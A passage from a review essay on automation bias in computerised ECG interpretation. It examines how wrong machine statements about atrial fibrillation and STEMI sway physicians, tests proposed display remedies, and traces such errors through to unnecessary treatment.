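Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a 2025 review, gives the example of a clinician who first judges that a patient with a torn aorta is having a heart attack, and who can't abandon that diagnosis when later findings suggest another. If anchoring explains why physicians accept incorrect computer interpretations, a printed "acute MI" persuades because they see it first. It should then persuade less if the physician reads the tracing beforehand or sees several candidate diagnoses together, and just as much if a person wrote it instead of a computer.

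Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, gave medical interns cases in which the wrong answer came from a colleague. In one, a patient with chest pain has a peptic ulcer, but the general practitioner's referral letter can suggest a myocardial infarction. An intern who examines this patient carefully but takes each finding as a sign of infarction has anchored on the letter. This is not automation bias, because the suggestion came from a person and she checked the evidence. She would show automation bias if a machine had printed "acute MI" and she had called a cardiologist without looking at the ST segment. In that case, she might have formed no judgement of her own to adjust.

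Wrong diagnoses can be hard to reject even when they don't come from a computer. In *Accepting Diagnostic Suggestions by Residents*, Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) asked 24 residents to judge suggested diagnoses for written cases. The residents found it easier to accept correct suggestions than to reject incorrect ones, a large difference (0.85 standard deviations). The Brno fellows showed the same imbalance with computer statements. Neither experiment shows whether physicians are more likely to accept a diagnosis when a computer supplies it. To test this, researchers would have to give physicians the same tracing with the same wrong diagnosis, telling some that it came from a colleague and others that it came from a computer.

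The second explanation is that agreeing with a statement takes less effort than checking it, which can mean measuring intervals in several leads. If so, wrong statements would persuade most when the tracing is slow to check or the physician is tired or busy. The systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found automation bias in single tasks, typically diagnoses that are hard to verify, although researchers had mostly linked it to doing several tasks at once. The review also warns that few of the studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

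Chiu and colleagues found that, in clinical practice, physicians changed more of the computer's statements on ECGs recorded outside normal working hours. It is unclear whether this contradicts the idea that tired people check less, because a physician may review a night-time ECG the next morning, and patients who need an ECG at night may have tracings that the software misreads more often.

Physicians may also come to trust a program that has been right many times, which would make them accept more wrong statements after a run of correct ones. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* tested this by giving residents correct suggestions followed by incorrect ones, or the reverse. The investigators expected more errors when the correct suggestions came first, but according to the title, the order made no difference. A short run in an experiment can't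 reproduce years of working with a reliable machine, though. The mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* can't show whether order matters, because every reader saw the correct suggestions first.

Finally, a wrong statement may persuade physicians by settling a doubt. If so, those who can't decide between two readings should be the easiest to sway. Tsai's residents fit this prediction, since wrong statements swayed a much larger share of the readings that would have been wrong anyway than of those that would have been right. But effort would produce the same pattern, because a tracing that is hard for a resident to read also takes more work to check. Time pressure does not seem essential, since the Brno fellows accepted many wrong statements without a time limit.

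Statements also affect how sure physicians feel. When the Brno cardiology fellows read an ECG correctly, their average confidence was 7.95 out of 10 without a statement and 8.17 with one. For the other fellows, it rose from 6.96 to 7.36. Even gains this small could change a treatment decision, which may be what happened to the residents in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*.

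### Reading first and seeing the statement later

If anchoring is the main problem, one remedy is to hide the computer's statement until the physician has recorded her own reading. Grauer's two physicians worked in this order, and nearly all their later changes moved towards the computer's answer, so committing to a reading first does not remove the computer's influence. The physician may also anchor on her own reading and, if it is wrong, dismiss a correct warning that she would have accepted had she seen it at the start. A fair test of delayed display would therefore need to count both the wrong statements that physicians reject and the right ones that they ignore.

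Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me*, propose a milder version, in which the physician sees the computer's diagnosis only if she asks for it. They did not test it, although some of their participants said they already read the tracing themselves before considering the suggestion. Support on request would work best for physicians who know when they need help. The Brno fellows' confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right, so many of those who most needed a second opinion might not have asked for one.

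### Four statements instead of one

Showing several answers at once can also weaken an anchor. In the last phase of the Brno experiment, the fellows had to pick the one correct statement out of four for each ECG. *The role of computerized diagnostic proposals* reports an odds ratio of 4.43 for a correct reading with four statements and suggests that manufacturers print several diagnoses to counter bias.

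That odds ratio does not compare four statements with none. The paper's table gives odds ratios of 1.40 for no statement, 10.87 for a correct single statement and 4.43 for four statements. The missing category is a wrong single statement, which must be the baseline for the other three. Compared with no statement, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{4.43}{1.40} \approx 3.2.$$

The fellows read about 42% of the ECGs correctly without help, so an odds ratio of 3.2 implies that they read about 70% correctly with four statements. The conversion is rough because the odds ratios are adjusted for confidence, experience and specialty, but the same method gives 85% for a single correct statement, which is close to the published accuracy.

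A rise from 42% to 70% is large, but it doesn't require any reduction in bias. Someone who knows nothing about ECGs will pick the right answer from a list of four 25% of the time. If the fellows knew the answer on 42% of the tracings and guessed at random on the rest, they would score

$$42\% + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 58\% \approx 57\%,$$

which is already half of the gain. If they could also rule out two of the three wrong answers whenever they were unsure, they would score 71%. Recognising a diagnosis on a list is easier than producing it from memory, and that alone could explain the result.

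The scoring also favored picking from a list, which gave the fellows the full wording of each diagnosis. In the first phase, they wrote their own diagnoses, and the scorers classed an answer as only "almost correct" if it omitted a detail. For example, a fellow might write "ventricular pacing" when the full answer was "atrial-triggered ventricular pacing".

The four-statement phase also always came last, after every fellow had read the same 100 ECGs twice and had seen the right diagnosis printed on half of them. The investigators concede that some "self-training" may have occurred, but point out that the phases were four weeks apart and that the fellows received no feedback. Having some fellows start with the four-statement phase would have removed this doubt.

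The investigators' explanation is that showing several statements prevents anchoring and encourages slower, more deliberate reasoning. They did not time the readings, so they can't show that anyone reasoned more slowly. They rely on the rank correlation between confidence and correctness, which for cardiology fellows was highest in this phase. But the difference was small (0.23 with four statements and 0.21 with none), and among the other fellows the correlation was lower with four statements (0.18) than with none (0.21).

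The most serious limit for practice is that the list always included the right answer, which a real program can't guarantee. If physicians had to choose from the list and it included the right answer only 60% of the time, an accuracy of 70% would fall to 42%, the same as with no help. In a clinic they could write their own answer instead, but the experiment does not show how often they would.

The experiment was also an unusually hard test of single statements, because half of them were wrong. By the same estimates, single statements would have done as well as the list if about 70% of them had been right. If 90% had been right, the fellows would have read about 80% of the ECGs correctly. Both estimates assume that the fellows would have responded to each statement as they did in the experiment. The result therefore justifies testing lists against a program with realistic accuracy, but it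 is weak evidence for replacing single statements with lists now.

### A number for the program's certainty

Physicians who trust a program because it is usually right need to know when it is likely to be wrong. Goddard and colleagues list up-to-date confidence levels among the design features that can reduce automation bias. Others include the position of advice on the screen and giving information instead of a recommendation.

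Knoery, Bond and colleagues tested the effect of displaying the computer's certainty in *SPICED-ACS*, an online survey run in March and April 2019. Ninety-one doctors, nurses, ambulance staff and other health workers saw 36 ECGs, of which 12 showed a STEMI, 12 were normal and 12 were borderline. A short history described a sweaty 45-year-old man with sudden chest pain, and participants had to decide whether he had a STEMI. Most ECGs carried a percentage presented as the computer's certainty that he did, which the investigators had generated at random within a low, medium or high range.

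The paper concludes that the certainty index improved accuracy, with an odds ratio of 1.063 (p = 0.004), but its own counts show lower accuracy with the index. Participants were right in 1,868 of 2,535 readings with an index (74%) and, by subtraction, in 574 of 727 without one (79%). The published 1.063 equals the share of wrong readings that had an index (81.3%) divided by the share of right readings that had one (76.5%). The paper therefore seems to report a higher error rate as a benefit.

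The odds ratios for each level of certainty, unlike the headline figure, agree with the counts. They imply these accuracies:

| Certainty shown for STEMI | Readings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 727 | 79% |
| Low (0–20%) | 815 | 81% |
| Medium (30–60%) | 906 | 75% |
| High (80–100%) | 814 | 65% |

Only the drop with a high index was statistically significant. Knoery and colleagues suggest that a low number made participants doubt the computer and look harder, while a high one encouraged them to rely on it. The paper's other results count against a simpler explanation, that some participants just followed the number. Two thirds of the tracings did not show a STEMI, so if the levels were spread evenly, following a low index would have led to the right answer more often than following a high one. But these participants should also have done clearly better with correct indexes than with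 incorrect ones, and the paper found no significant difference.

The ECGs with a high index may also have been harder to interpret, if each ECG kept the same index for everyone. The counts fit a survey in which 8 ECGs had no index, 9 had a low one, 10 had a medium one and 9 had a high one.

Even without these problems, the survey's random index couldn't show the effect of a useful one, which would be high mainly when the program was right. The survey does give a reason for caution, since physicians may respond to a high index whether or not it means anything.

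### Making the check easier

If physicians agree with the computer because checking its interpretation is laborious, the display could make checking easier by highlighting the evidence. Grundgeiger and colleagues asked 23 physicians at a hospital in Würzburg, Germany, to diagnose nine ECGs, apparently in the same exploratory study that Baum and colleagues describe. Three ECGs were plain, three had the relevant segments marked in colour, and three came with a written diagnosis. Each ECG appeared equally often in each form.

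Accuracy averaged 56% on the plain ECGs, 66% on the marked ones and 80% on those with a diagnosis. Only the difference between 56% and 80% was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that marking improves accuracy. Eye tracking showed that the marks drew physicians' attention to the relevant segments, which took up 50% of their viewing time when marked and 31% when unmarked. But physicians who looked at these segments longer were no more accurate. Many participants called the marks distracting and hard to ignore, and some felt biased towards the marked segments.

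When an ECG came with a written diagnosis, physicians spent 32% of their time on the relevant segments, almost the same share as on the plain ECGs. They evidently did not use the diagnosis to focus on the waves that could confirm it. They may have checked it while reading the tracing as a whole, or trusted it without checking.

The physicians in this study were told that the algorithm was "very good but not perfect", but every mark and diagnosis was correct, so the results can't show which form of help is safer when it is wrong. A wrong mark could draw attention away from the segment that matters, while a wrong diagnosis at least leaves the physician free to look anywhere. Outside cardiology, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that adding explanations to biased AI predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 61.7% to 63.9%, not a significant gain.

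In guided reading, the physician examines the ECG before the computer suggests any diagnosis. Cairns, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation*, built a program that leads the physician through the ECG with questions and prompts. It compares her answers with written diagnostic criteria and lists every diagnosis for which at least half of the criteria are met. Because the program relies on her observations, it can't catch a feature she has missed.

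In their trial, Cairns and colleagues asked 49 participants, including students, junior doctors and cardiology specialists, to read five ECGs in the usual way and five with the program. They report accuracies of 42.6% without the program and 51.4% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.185). Even this modest gain is doubtful. The paper breaks down 139 of the 160 readings made with the program by the number of diagnoses listed, and participants were right in 58 of them (42%). If they had been right in all of the other 21, their accuracy with the program would have been 49%, still below the reported 51.4%.

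Real lists can fall well short of the Brno ones. In the same breakdown, the right diagnosis was on the list in 53 of the 139 readings, or 38%. The paper also concludes that as many as seven suggestions improve human accuracy, because participants were right 70% of the time when the program listed seven, but that figure comes from only ten readings. With eight suggestions, they were right in two of eight readings.

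Guided reading took an average of 630 seconds per ECG, compared with 109 seconds for the usual method. Participants got faster with practice, by about 130 seconds on average, but a guided reading would still take more than four times as long as an ordinary one. The program also prompted participants to look for misplaced leads, but they detected them no more often than before.

A checklist is a cheaper way to structure the check, but the results are mixed. *Content-Specific Checklists*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists a 2013 experiment in which cardiology fellows averaged 0.39 errors with an ECG checklist and 1.04 without. *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) reported no overall benefit among 40 first-year residents and 21 cardiology fellows. One of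 its checklists warned readers about cognitive biases and did not help even on cases designed to induce bias, so telling physicians to beware of anchoring is unlikely to be enough. The other prompted readers to recall what they knew about ECGs, and the investigators thought that checklists might still help novices.

### From experiments to patients

These changes have faced very different tests:

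| Change in display | Was the advice ever wrong? | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Four statements | Three of the four were wrong, but the right one was always there | ECGs on paper |
| Certainty index | Yes, the numbers were random | Online survey |
| Marked segments | No | Office in a hospital |
| Guided reading | No planted errors, but the right diagnosis was often missing | Classroom and online |

None of these four experiments involved patients under a physician's care. Many machines already print "possible", "probable" or "consider" before a diagnosis as a crude certainty index, but Knoery and colleagues say that the effect of these words is unknown. AHRQ also lists a clinical trial that tested a checklist of possible diagnoses, not specific to ECGs, with primary care physicians and found no significant difference.

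The main objection to hiding or delaying the computer's statements is that some are correct warnings. The SGEM (2026), an emergency medicine podcast, notes that when physicians miss an occlusion myocardial infarction (a heart attack caused by an acutely blocked coronary artery), the patient waits longer to have the artery reopened.

The delay from hiding the computer's statement would depend on who sees the tracing. A physician who reads it immediately would lose some of the time that statements save, but not much, since an ordinary reading in Cairns's trial took less than two minutes. The danger is greater when a technician records the ECG and nobody qualified looks at it for an hour, because the technician would not see the printed "acute MI" that prompts a call to a physician.

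A hospital could get around this by showing urgent warnings at once and delaying everything else. But physicians would soon learn that a blank space means the software found nothing urgent. If the software misses an infarction, the blank could mislead them in much the same way as a printed "normal".

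## Wrong atrial fibrillation statements and the treatment that follows

An experiment can show that a wrong statement changes what physicians write, but not whether a patient ends up taking a drug she doesn't need. Several groups have therefore studied the records of patients whose ECGs the software had wrongly labeled "atrial fibrillation". They checked whether the physician had corrected the statement and what happened to the patient next.

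### Rhythms that a program mistakes for AF

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, the Swedish primary care study, says that no known publication describes in detail how programs detect AF on standard ECGs. It suggests that programs probably combine irregular intervals with either missing P waves or many scattered, irregular ones.

A rhythm that is irregular for some other reason can therefore pass for AF if the program overlooks its P waves. The Swedish experts worked out the true rhythm on 89 ECGs with a wrong statement:

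| True rhythm | Printed as AF | Printed as atrial flutter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm with premature beats | 40 | 4 |
| Normal rhythm that varied or paused | 7 | 1 |
| Second-degree heart block | 6 | 0 |
| Some other fast rhythm | 4 | 9 |
| Atrial pacing with premature beats | 3 | 1 |
| Regular normal rhythm | 2 | 12 |

Premature beats were by far the most common cause of false AF interpretations. An extra beat from the atria arrives early and a pause usually follows, which makes the intervals between beats irregular. The early beat has a P wave, but the P wave may have an unusual shape or be hidden in the previous beat's T wave.

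In one form of second-degree heart block, the signal takes longer to pass from the atria to the ventricles with each beat, until one signal fails to get through and the cycle starts again. This makes the QRS complexes irregular and varies the interval between each P wave and the QRS complex that follows it. *Can we trust our ECG machines?* (Wetherell, 2014) shows a tracing of this rhythm that a machine had labelled AF. The patient needed a pacemaker. Physicians often give beta-blockers to slow the heart in AF, but these drugs can make heart block worse. A physician who believed the printout could therefore have harmed the patient even without prescribing an anticoagulant.

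Electrical noise and movement can also look like atrial activity. The Swedish experts saw some disturbance on 36 of the 89 ECGs, and a major one on nine. On one tracing, a patient's moving left leg produced a series of waves that the program mislabeled as flutter. A physician could have spotted the error by checking lead I, which measures only the voltage between the two arms and showed no such waves.

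The program was wrong far more often when it printed atrial flutter (27 of 80 statements, or 34%) than when it printed AF (62 of 908, or 7%). Flutter waves are regular, so a steady tremor or another fast rhythm can imitate them.

Physicians make some of the same mistakes as the computer. In *Atrial fibrillation?*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, the computer wrongly reported AF in a patient with lung disease, and the overreading physician confirmed it. The rhythm was normal, with premature beats from several places in the atria, a pattern the blog lists among those as thoroughly irregular as AF. Wetherell's article urges general practitioners to ignore their machines, but she had to correct one of its five examples. She had presented it as a false AF statement, but the printed tracing showed atrial flutter, for which physicians prescribe the same anticoagulants.

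### From the printout to the prescription

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, collected 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients that the computer had labeled as AF. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients (35%). The percentage is higher for patients because those 382 had just over one mislabeled ECG each on average, while patients who did have AF seem to have had several correctly labeled ones.

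The physicians who ordered the ECGs did not correct the wrong statement for 92 of the 382 patients. Physicians then gave 39 patients unnecessary treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm, and ordered unnecessary tests for 90.

The Swedish study covered 31 primary care centres in the first half of 2016 and used only the first ECG from each patient. Its figures are therefore best compared with Bogun's figures per patient. In both studies, a patient received the wrong treatment only if three things happened:

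$$\Pr(\text{wrongly treated}) = \Pr(\text{statement wrong}) \times \Pr(\text{accepted if wrong}) \times \Pr(\text{treated if accepted}).$$

| | Bogun and colleagues | Swedish study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a statement of AF (or flutter, in Sweden) | 1,085 | 988 |
| Statement wrong | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| Wrong statement accepted | 92 of 382 (24%) | 36 of 77 (47%) |
| Treated after acceptance | 39 of 92 (42%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
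| Wrongly treated, as a share of all patients with the statement | 3.6% | 1.2% |

The three Swedish percentages multiply to 1.4%. The lower figure, 12 of 988, is correct only if nobody wrongly treated the 12 patients for whom the investigators could not find the physician's own reading. The Swedish count covers only anticoagulants. One patient received a beta-blocker and one received digoxin, another drug that slows the heart, but the paper does not say whether these two were among the 12 in that count.

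Wrong treatment was three times as common among Bogun's patients because their AF statements were wrong four times as often. The Swedish physicians were worse at catching errors than the physicians in Bogun's study. If they had faced Bogun's error rate and responded to wrong statements in the same way, they would have wrongly treated about 5.5% of patients with an AF statement.

The physicians may have accepted so many wrong statements for several reasons. They were general practitioners, while Bogun's study took place in a hospital. The few errors a better program still makes may be harder to spot, and the Swedish investigators say several errors in their study were. Physicians may also check less when the program is usually right. The records can't show which of these reasons mattered.

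The same 39 patients in Bogun's study appear as different percentages in different publications. The study's abstract gives 10%, out of all 382 patients with a wrong statement. The Swedish paper reports that misdiagnosis changed the management of 42% of patients, counting only the 92 whose physician had not corrected the statement. Both calculations are correct. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication, mistakenly reports that physicians treated 24% of the patients with a wrong statement. That is the share whose statement went uncorrected, and fewer than half of those patients received treatment.

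In *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs of all kinds. The software had printed AF on 938 of them and was wrong on 98 of those (10%). It had missed AF on another 119. Only 17 of these 217 errors (7.8%) went uncorrected, a far lower rate than in the other two studies. But the investigators counted an error as corrected if a repeat ECG produced a different computer statement, so the figure does not reflect physicians' corrections alone. It also combines false AF with missed AF. The Swedish paper gives an 85% correction rate for false AF in Bae's study, which would mean that about 15 of the 17 uncorrected errors were false AF statements.

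A fourth estimate comes from a 2019 study by Smith, who quotes it on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog. When the Veritas program was wrong about AF, the reading after a physician's review was right 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 52% to 71%). Another passage from the study, also on the blog, describes 38 uncorrected readings as 62% of the program's errors, which would mean that physicians corrected only 38%. The second passage probably has the percentages reversed, because an interval of 52% to 71% fits a sample of about 100 errors, of which physicians corrected 62 and left 38.

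### What the records can't show

These studies measure how often physicians accepted wrong statements. They can't show how often the statements changed a physician's reading, because nobody read the same ECGs with the statement hidden. Tsai's residents would have made about 43% of the computer's errors (27 of 63) without seeing its interpretation. If the same proportion held in Sweden, the printout would have caused about seven of the 12 anticoagulant prescriptions, and the physicians would have written the other five without it. The true split could be quite different, because the residents had no patients to treat.

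The reference readings are also uncertain. The Swedish experts had picked the ECGs by their AF statements, so they knew what the software had printed on every one. If the first two experts both accepted a false statement, it counted as correct. Experts can also disagree about AF. *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* compared two cardiologists' readings of 1,843 single-lead ECGs. At least one diagnosed AF on 270, but both did so on only 144. Agreement is probably better on standard 12-lead ECGs, which give a reader much more information.

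### Harm to patients

The Swedish investigators found no major bleeding in the records of the 12 patients who took anticoagulants by mistake, but 12 patients are too few to show much about the danger. The paper gives the usual rate of major bleeding on these drugs as 2.9 to 4.3 per 100 patients a year. If each of the 12 had taken them for a year, the expected number of major bleeds would be about 0.35 to 0.5, and the chance of seeing none would be 60% to 70%.

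If the computer read the ECGs of 100,000 patients as AF and physicians wrongly gave anticoagulants to 1.2% of them for a year, 1,200 people would take the drugs and about 35 to 52 would have a major bleed. Patients without AF take this risk without the benefit that justifies it.

Bae and colleagues likewise found inappropriate tests and treatment but no serious consequences. Much of the recorded harm is worry, wasted visits and unnecessary procedures. In Sweden, physicians sent ten patients to an emergency department and referred one for cardioversion, which uses an electric shock or drugs to restore a normal rhythm. About half of the patients with a wrong statement had come for a routine visit, and only 3% had come with palpitations. For many, the printout was probably the only reason anyone considered AF.

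Individual cases show that the drugs can cause harm short of a major bleed. *The Primacy of the Primary Data* (Knight, 2019) describes a 68-year-old woman with mild palpitations who wore a heart monitor for two weeks. According to the report, she was in AF 4% of the time, and her physician prescribed the anticoagulant apixaban. A few days later she arrived at an emergency room confused, and the staff diagnosed a drug reaction. Knight examined the recordings and found only artefact.

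### How a false diagnosis stays in the record

Because of a wrong statement, 43 of Bogun's patients were given a final diagnosis of paroxysmal AF, the kind that comes and goes. That is slightly more than the number who received the wrong treatment. This diagnosis is especially hard to remove because a later normal ECG doesn't contradict it. A physician who sees a normal rhythm will reasonably assume the patient is between episodes. To find the mistake, she would have to look at the original tracing.

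A physician who wants to check an earlier diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (AF) may not be able to see the original ECG. Knight points out that electronic records mostly store reports instead of recordings. When he wrote, for example, one widely used system let physicians see another hospital's ECG report but not the ECG. He also thinks that once a heart rhythm specialist has diagnosed AF, nobody is likely to question the diagnosis for the rest of the patient's life.

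A false entry in the patient's record could also make the next false statement more convincing. If the record says "paroxysmal AF" and the machine prints "atrial fibrillation" over an irregular rhythm, the physician seems to have two independent reasons to believe the diagnosis, though both may come from software that misread the same premature beats. Of the 12 Swedish patients on unnecessary anticoagulants, five later received a correct diagnosis, and the paper reports no correction for the other seven.

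### AF that the software misses

Bogun's study and the Swedish one could not count missed AF because they included only ECGs on which the software had reported AF. In Bae's study, the software missed AF on 119 ECGs, more than the 98 on which it falsely reported AF, and it detected about 88% of all AF cases. It labelled most of the missed cases as some other fast rhythm. Errors were more likely when the heart was beating quickly or the atrial activity was faint.

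Whether programs more often report false AF or miss real AF depends on the patients. Katoh and colleagues found that 54 of 1,108 inappropriate statements from Japanese check-ups were AF errors, mostly false AF in people with premature beats or a naturally varying rhythm. At a cardiology clinic, where AF is more common, 51 of 272 inappropriate statements were failures to detect AF. The task force suspects that the program mistook large fibrillation waves for P waves.

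Counting only false AF statements could therefore make a harmful change look like an improvement. If a manufacturer made its criteria for AF stricter, fewer patients would receive anticoagulants by mistake, but more would go without anticoagulants they needed. A study designed like Bogun's would measure only the drop in mistaken treatment.

### Newer software and smartwatches

The Cedars-Sinai and Polish studies of 12-lead machines don't trace errors through to treatment. Physicians at Cedars-Sinai deleted 28.3% of the abnormal-rhythm terms in the reports they changed, but Chiu and colleagues could not link these edits to patient outcomes. The 2025 Polish study by Kraik and colleagues gives examples of familiar errors. The machine labeled the ECG of a 78-year-old man with first-degree heart block as AF and that of an 85-year-old man with a pacemaker as atrial flutter.

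A newer device did much better in *Clinical evaluation of a spot-check ECG for the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation* (2026). It identified 148 of 165 people with AF (90%) and did not report AF in any of the 169 with a normal rhythm. But the main analysis left out six people whose recordings the device had rejected as noise and two who had another rhythm. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how the device would perform with artefact and rhythms that resemble AF, which cause so many false AF statements.

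Physicians' response to a wrong label may have changed too. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), each participant read 40 smartwatch tracings, half of them with a wrong automated label. Participants diagnosed AF on 13.2% of the tracings that showed a normal rhythm. Half of those tracings had a false AF label, so physicians accepted at most about 26% of the false labels, the rate if every mistake was on a falsely labeled tracing. The paper's reported specificity would put the limit at 30%. Either limit is well below the 47% in Swedish practice. But participants could answer that they would consult a colleague, and seeing wrong labels on half of the tracings may have made them suspicious. Participants who often saw single-lead ECGs had less than half the odds of misreading AF, while years in practice made no clear difference.

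### A second reading before anticoagulation

The current American guideline, *2023 ACC/AHA/ACCP/HRS Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (Joglar and Chung, 2024), recommends that a clinician make the first diagnosis of AF by looking at the signals, whatever device recorded them. The recommendation, as given in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, is of the strongest class, but it has two gaps. The first is that physicians who are supposed to check the tracing can still accept the error, as many of Bogun's and the Swedish physicians did. The second is that it applies only to people "without a known history of AF", so it doesn't cover rechecking a false diagnosis that is already in the record.

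A more skilled second reader might be a more reliable safeguard. In nine of the Swedish cases, someone asked a cardiologist for an opinion, and the cardiologist corrected the statement every time. Nine cases are too few to prove much, because the true correction rate could still be about 70%, close to the 72% that Anh found among cardiologists who overread false AF statements without seeing the patient. The general practitioners who asked for help may also have already doubted the printout and told the cardiologist so.

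Every patient in Sweden who starts an anticoagulant goes to an anticoagulation service, and the Swedish investigators suggest that physicians there who are skilled at reading ECGs give the tracing a second reading. If those physicians had caught 72% of the errors, they would have spared eight or nine of the 12 patients.

The workload would be small. In the whole region of about 200,000 people, 988 patients had an AF or flutter statement in six months, or about 38 a week. At the 97 seconds per ECG that Grauer and colleagues cite for a cardiologist, reading all of them would take about an hour a week, and the service would need to read only those of patients starting treatment. The reviewer should probably see the tracing before seeing the computer statement or the first physician's diagnosis. Otherwise the two could look like independent agreement, even if the first physician had only copied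 the computer statement.

Wetherell's more drastic remedy is for general practitioners to switch off the automated diagnosis and read the ECG themselves. This would remove the software's correct suggestions along with the false ones. A review at the anticoagulation service keeps the correct suggestions, but it can't help patients whose AF both the software and the physician missed, because nobody would refer them.

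## Missed and false heart attacks in ambulances and emergency departments

A wrong computer statement about a heart attack can harm a patient within the hour, whereas a false "atrial fibrillation" usually does so over months. The preferred treatment for a STEMI is primary angioplasty, in which a cardiologist threads a catheter into the blocked artery and opens it with a balloon. If the ambulance crew has recorded an ECG that shows a STEMI, the hospital can "activate" its catheter laboratory, where the procedure is done, by calling the team together before the patient arrives. Some crews rely on the computer statement to judge whether the ECG shows a STEMI.

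### How a program decides on STEMI

A program measures how far the ST segment lies above the baseline in each lead and checks whether that height exceeds a threshold in at least two neighbouring leads. Neighbouring leads face adjoining parts of the heart, so a blocked artery should raise the ST segment in several of them, while a faulty chest electrode may distort only one.

*Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform* describes a detector of this kind. It measures the ST segment at a fixed point in each lead and counts at least 0.1 millivolts (1 mm on the printed tracing) as elevation and 0.05 to 0.1 as borderline. It then examines the leads in groups, such as V1 to V4 for the front wall of the heart. According to *e-Transmission of ECGs for expert consultation results in improved triage and treatment*, the ambulance protocol in Rotterdam requires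 0.2 mV in two adjacent front-wall leads but only 0.1 mV in two leads elsewhere. If a patient has 0.15 mV of ST elevation in V2 and V3 and none in the other leads, the wearable device registers elevation in both, but the tracing does not count as a STEMI in Rotterdam.

Several harmless or unrelated conditions also raise the ST segment. Lai, Lui and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of a prehospital electrocardiogram rule-based algorithm for ST-elevation myocardial infarction*, reviewed 255 false STEMI statements from Hong Kong ambulances. Early repolarisation, a normal variant common in young people, explained 97 of them. Left bundle branch block accounted for 40, a heart rate above 140 for 34, thickened ventricles for 23 and artefact for 22.

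Left bundle branch block can hide or imitate an infarction because it shifts the ST segments by itself. McLaren (2022), in a teaching page for Emergency Medicine Cases, shows the tracing of a 60-year-old with chest pain and this block. The computer missed a completely blocked artery, but the ambulance crew took the patient straight to the catheter laboratory.

Other infarctions raise the ST segment too little to reach the program's threshold, or have not yet raised it when the crew records the ECG. Lai and colleagues found 22 patients who left hospital with a diagnosis of STEMI after the ambulance's ECG program had reported none. In 13 of them, the ECG changed only after they reached the emergency department. Changing the thresholds would not have caught those 13, but a second ECG might have.

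### False alarms against misses

Manufacturers have balanced missed infarctions against false alarms in different ways. *A Novel Algorithm for Improving the Prehospital Diagnostic Accuracy* (2023) criticises current programs for favouring sensitivity and producing many false positives, but some programs that researchers have tested in ambulances do the opposite.

After San Diego's ambulance service replaced all 110 of its monitors in December 2010, the share of the monitors' STEMI statements that were correct fell from 70% to 37%. The service complained, and the manufacturer revised the program. *Prehospital Acute ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction Identification in San Diego* (Coffey, Serra and colleagues, 2018) compared the six months before the revision with the six months after it. False STEMI statements fell from 150 to 40 and correct ones rose from 84 to 98, so the share that were correct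 rose from 36% to 71%. Much of the gain came from a correction involving right bundle branch block, a conduction failure on the right side of the heart, which had contributed to 57 of the false alarms before the revision and to 3 after it.

Nobody knows whether the revised program also missed more infarctions. Coffey and colleagues asked hospitals to report missed STEMIs and received no reports, but they doubt that this means there were none. The service recorded more than 1,300 ECGs a month, and the hospitals' records were not otherwise linked to the ambulance records. The investigators acknowledge that the revision may have reduced false alarms but increased misses, which they consider the more worrying error.

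### STEMI, OMI and what counts as a miss

Diagnosing STEMI depends on measuring ST elevation. Lai's readers applied the international standard, the Fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction, which requires new ST elevation of at least 1 mm in two neighbouring leads. In V2 and V3 the threshold is 1.5 mm for women, 2 mm for men aged 40 or over and 2.5 mm for younger men. The readers used separate criteria for left bundle branch block and paced rhythms.

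Occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) is defined instead by the state of the artery. Lai and colleagues describe it as a type 1 infarction, which begins with a damaged plaque in the artery wall. In their description, a major artery on the heart's surface is suddenly blocked, completely or almost completely, and the muscle is dying because too little blood reaches it by other routes. A paramedic can check the STEMI criteria with a ruler, but confirming an occlusion requires an angiogram (an X-ray image of the arteries), and the artery may have partly reopened by then.

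The two definitions only partly overlap. Lai and colleagues cite a study by Meyers and others in which 38% of patients with OMI did not meet the STEMI criteria. At that rate, 62 of every 100 patients with OMI would meet the criteria. A program that detects 95% of STEMIs would find about 59 of those 62 and miss 3 by the STEMI standard. By the OMI standard, it would miss 41 of the 100, unless it also flagged some of the other 38.

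Whether a physician has accepted a wrong statement also depends on the definition. If the program reports "not STEMI" for one of those 38 patients and the physician agrees, she has accepted a correct statement under the STEMI criteria but made an error of omission under the OMI definition. Lai's readers followed the STEMI criteria and classed "STEMI equivalents" (ECG patterns that suggest a blocked artery without the required ST elevation) as not STEMI, because the program's designers had not built it to find them.

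McLaren argues that the STEMI criteria are a bigger problem than the software. He cites a study of emergency activations for STEMI, on which he was the lead author. A quarter of the patients' first ECGs didn't meet the criteria but were diagnostic of an occlusion, so a program that applies the criteria perfectly will miss all of these occlusions. He also points out that such programs can't compare an ECG with an earlier one or take the patient into account.

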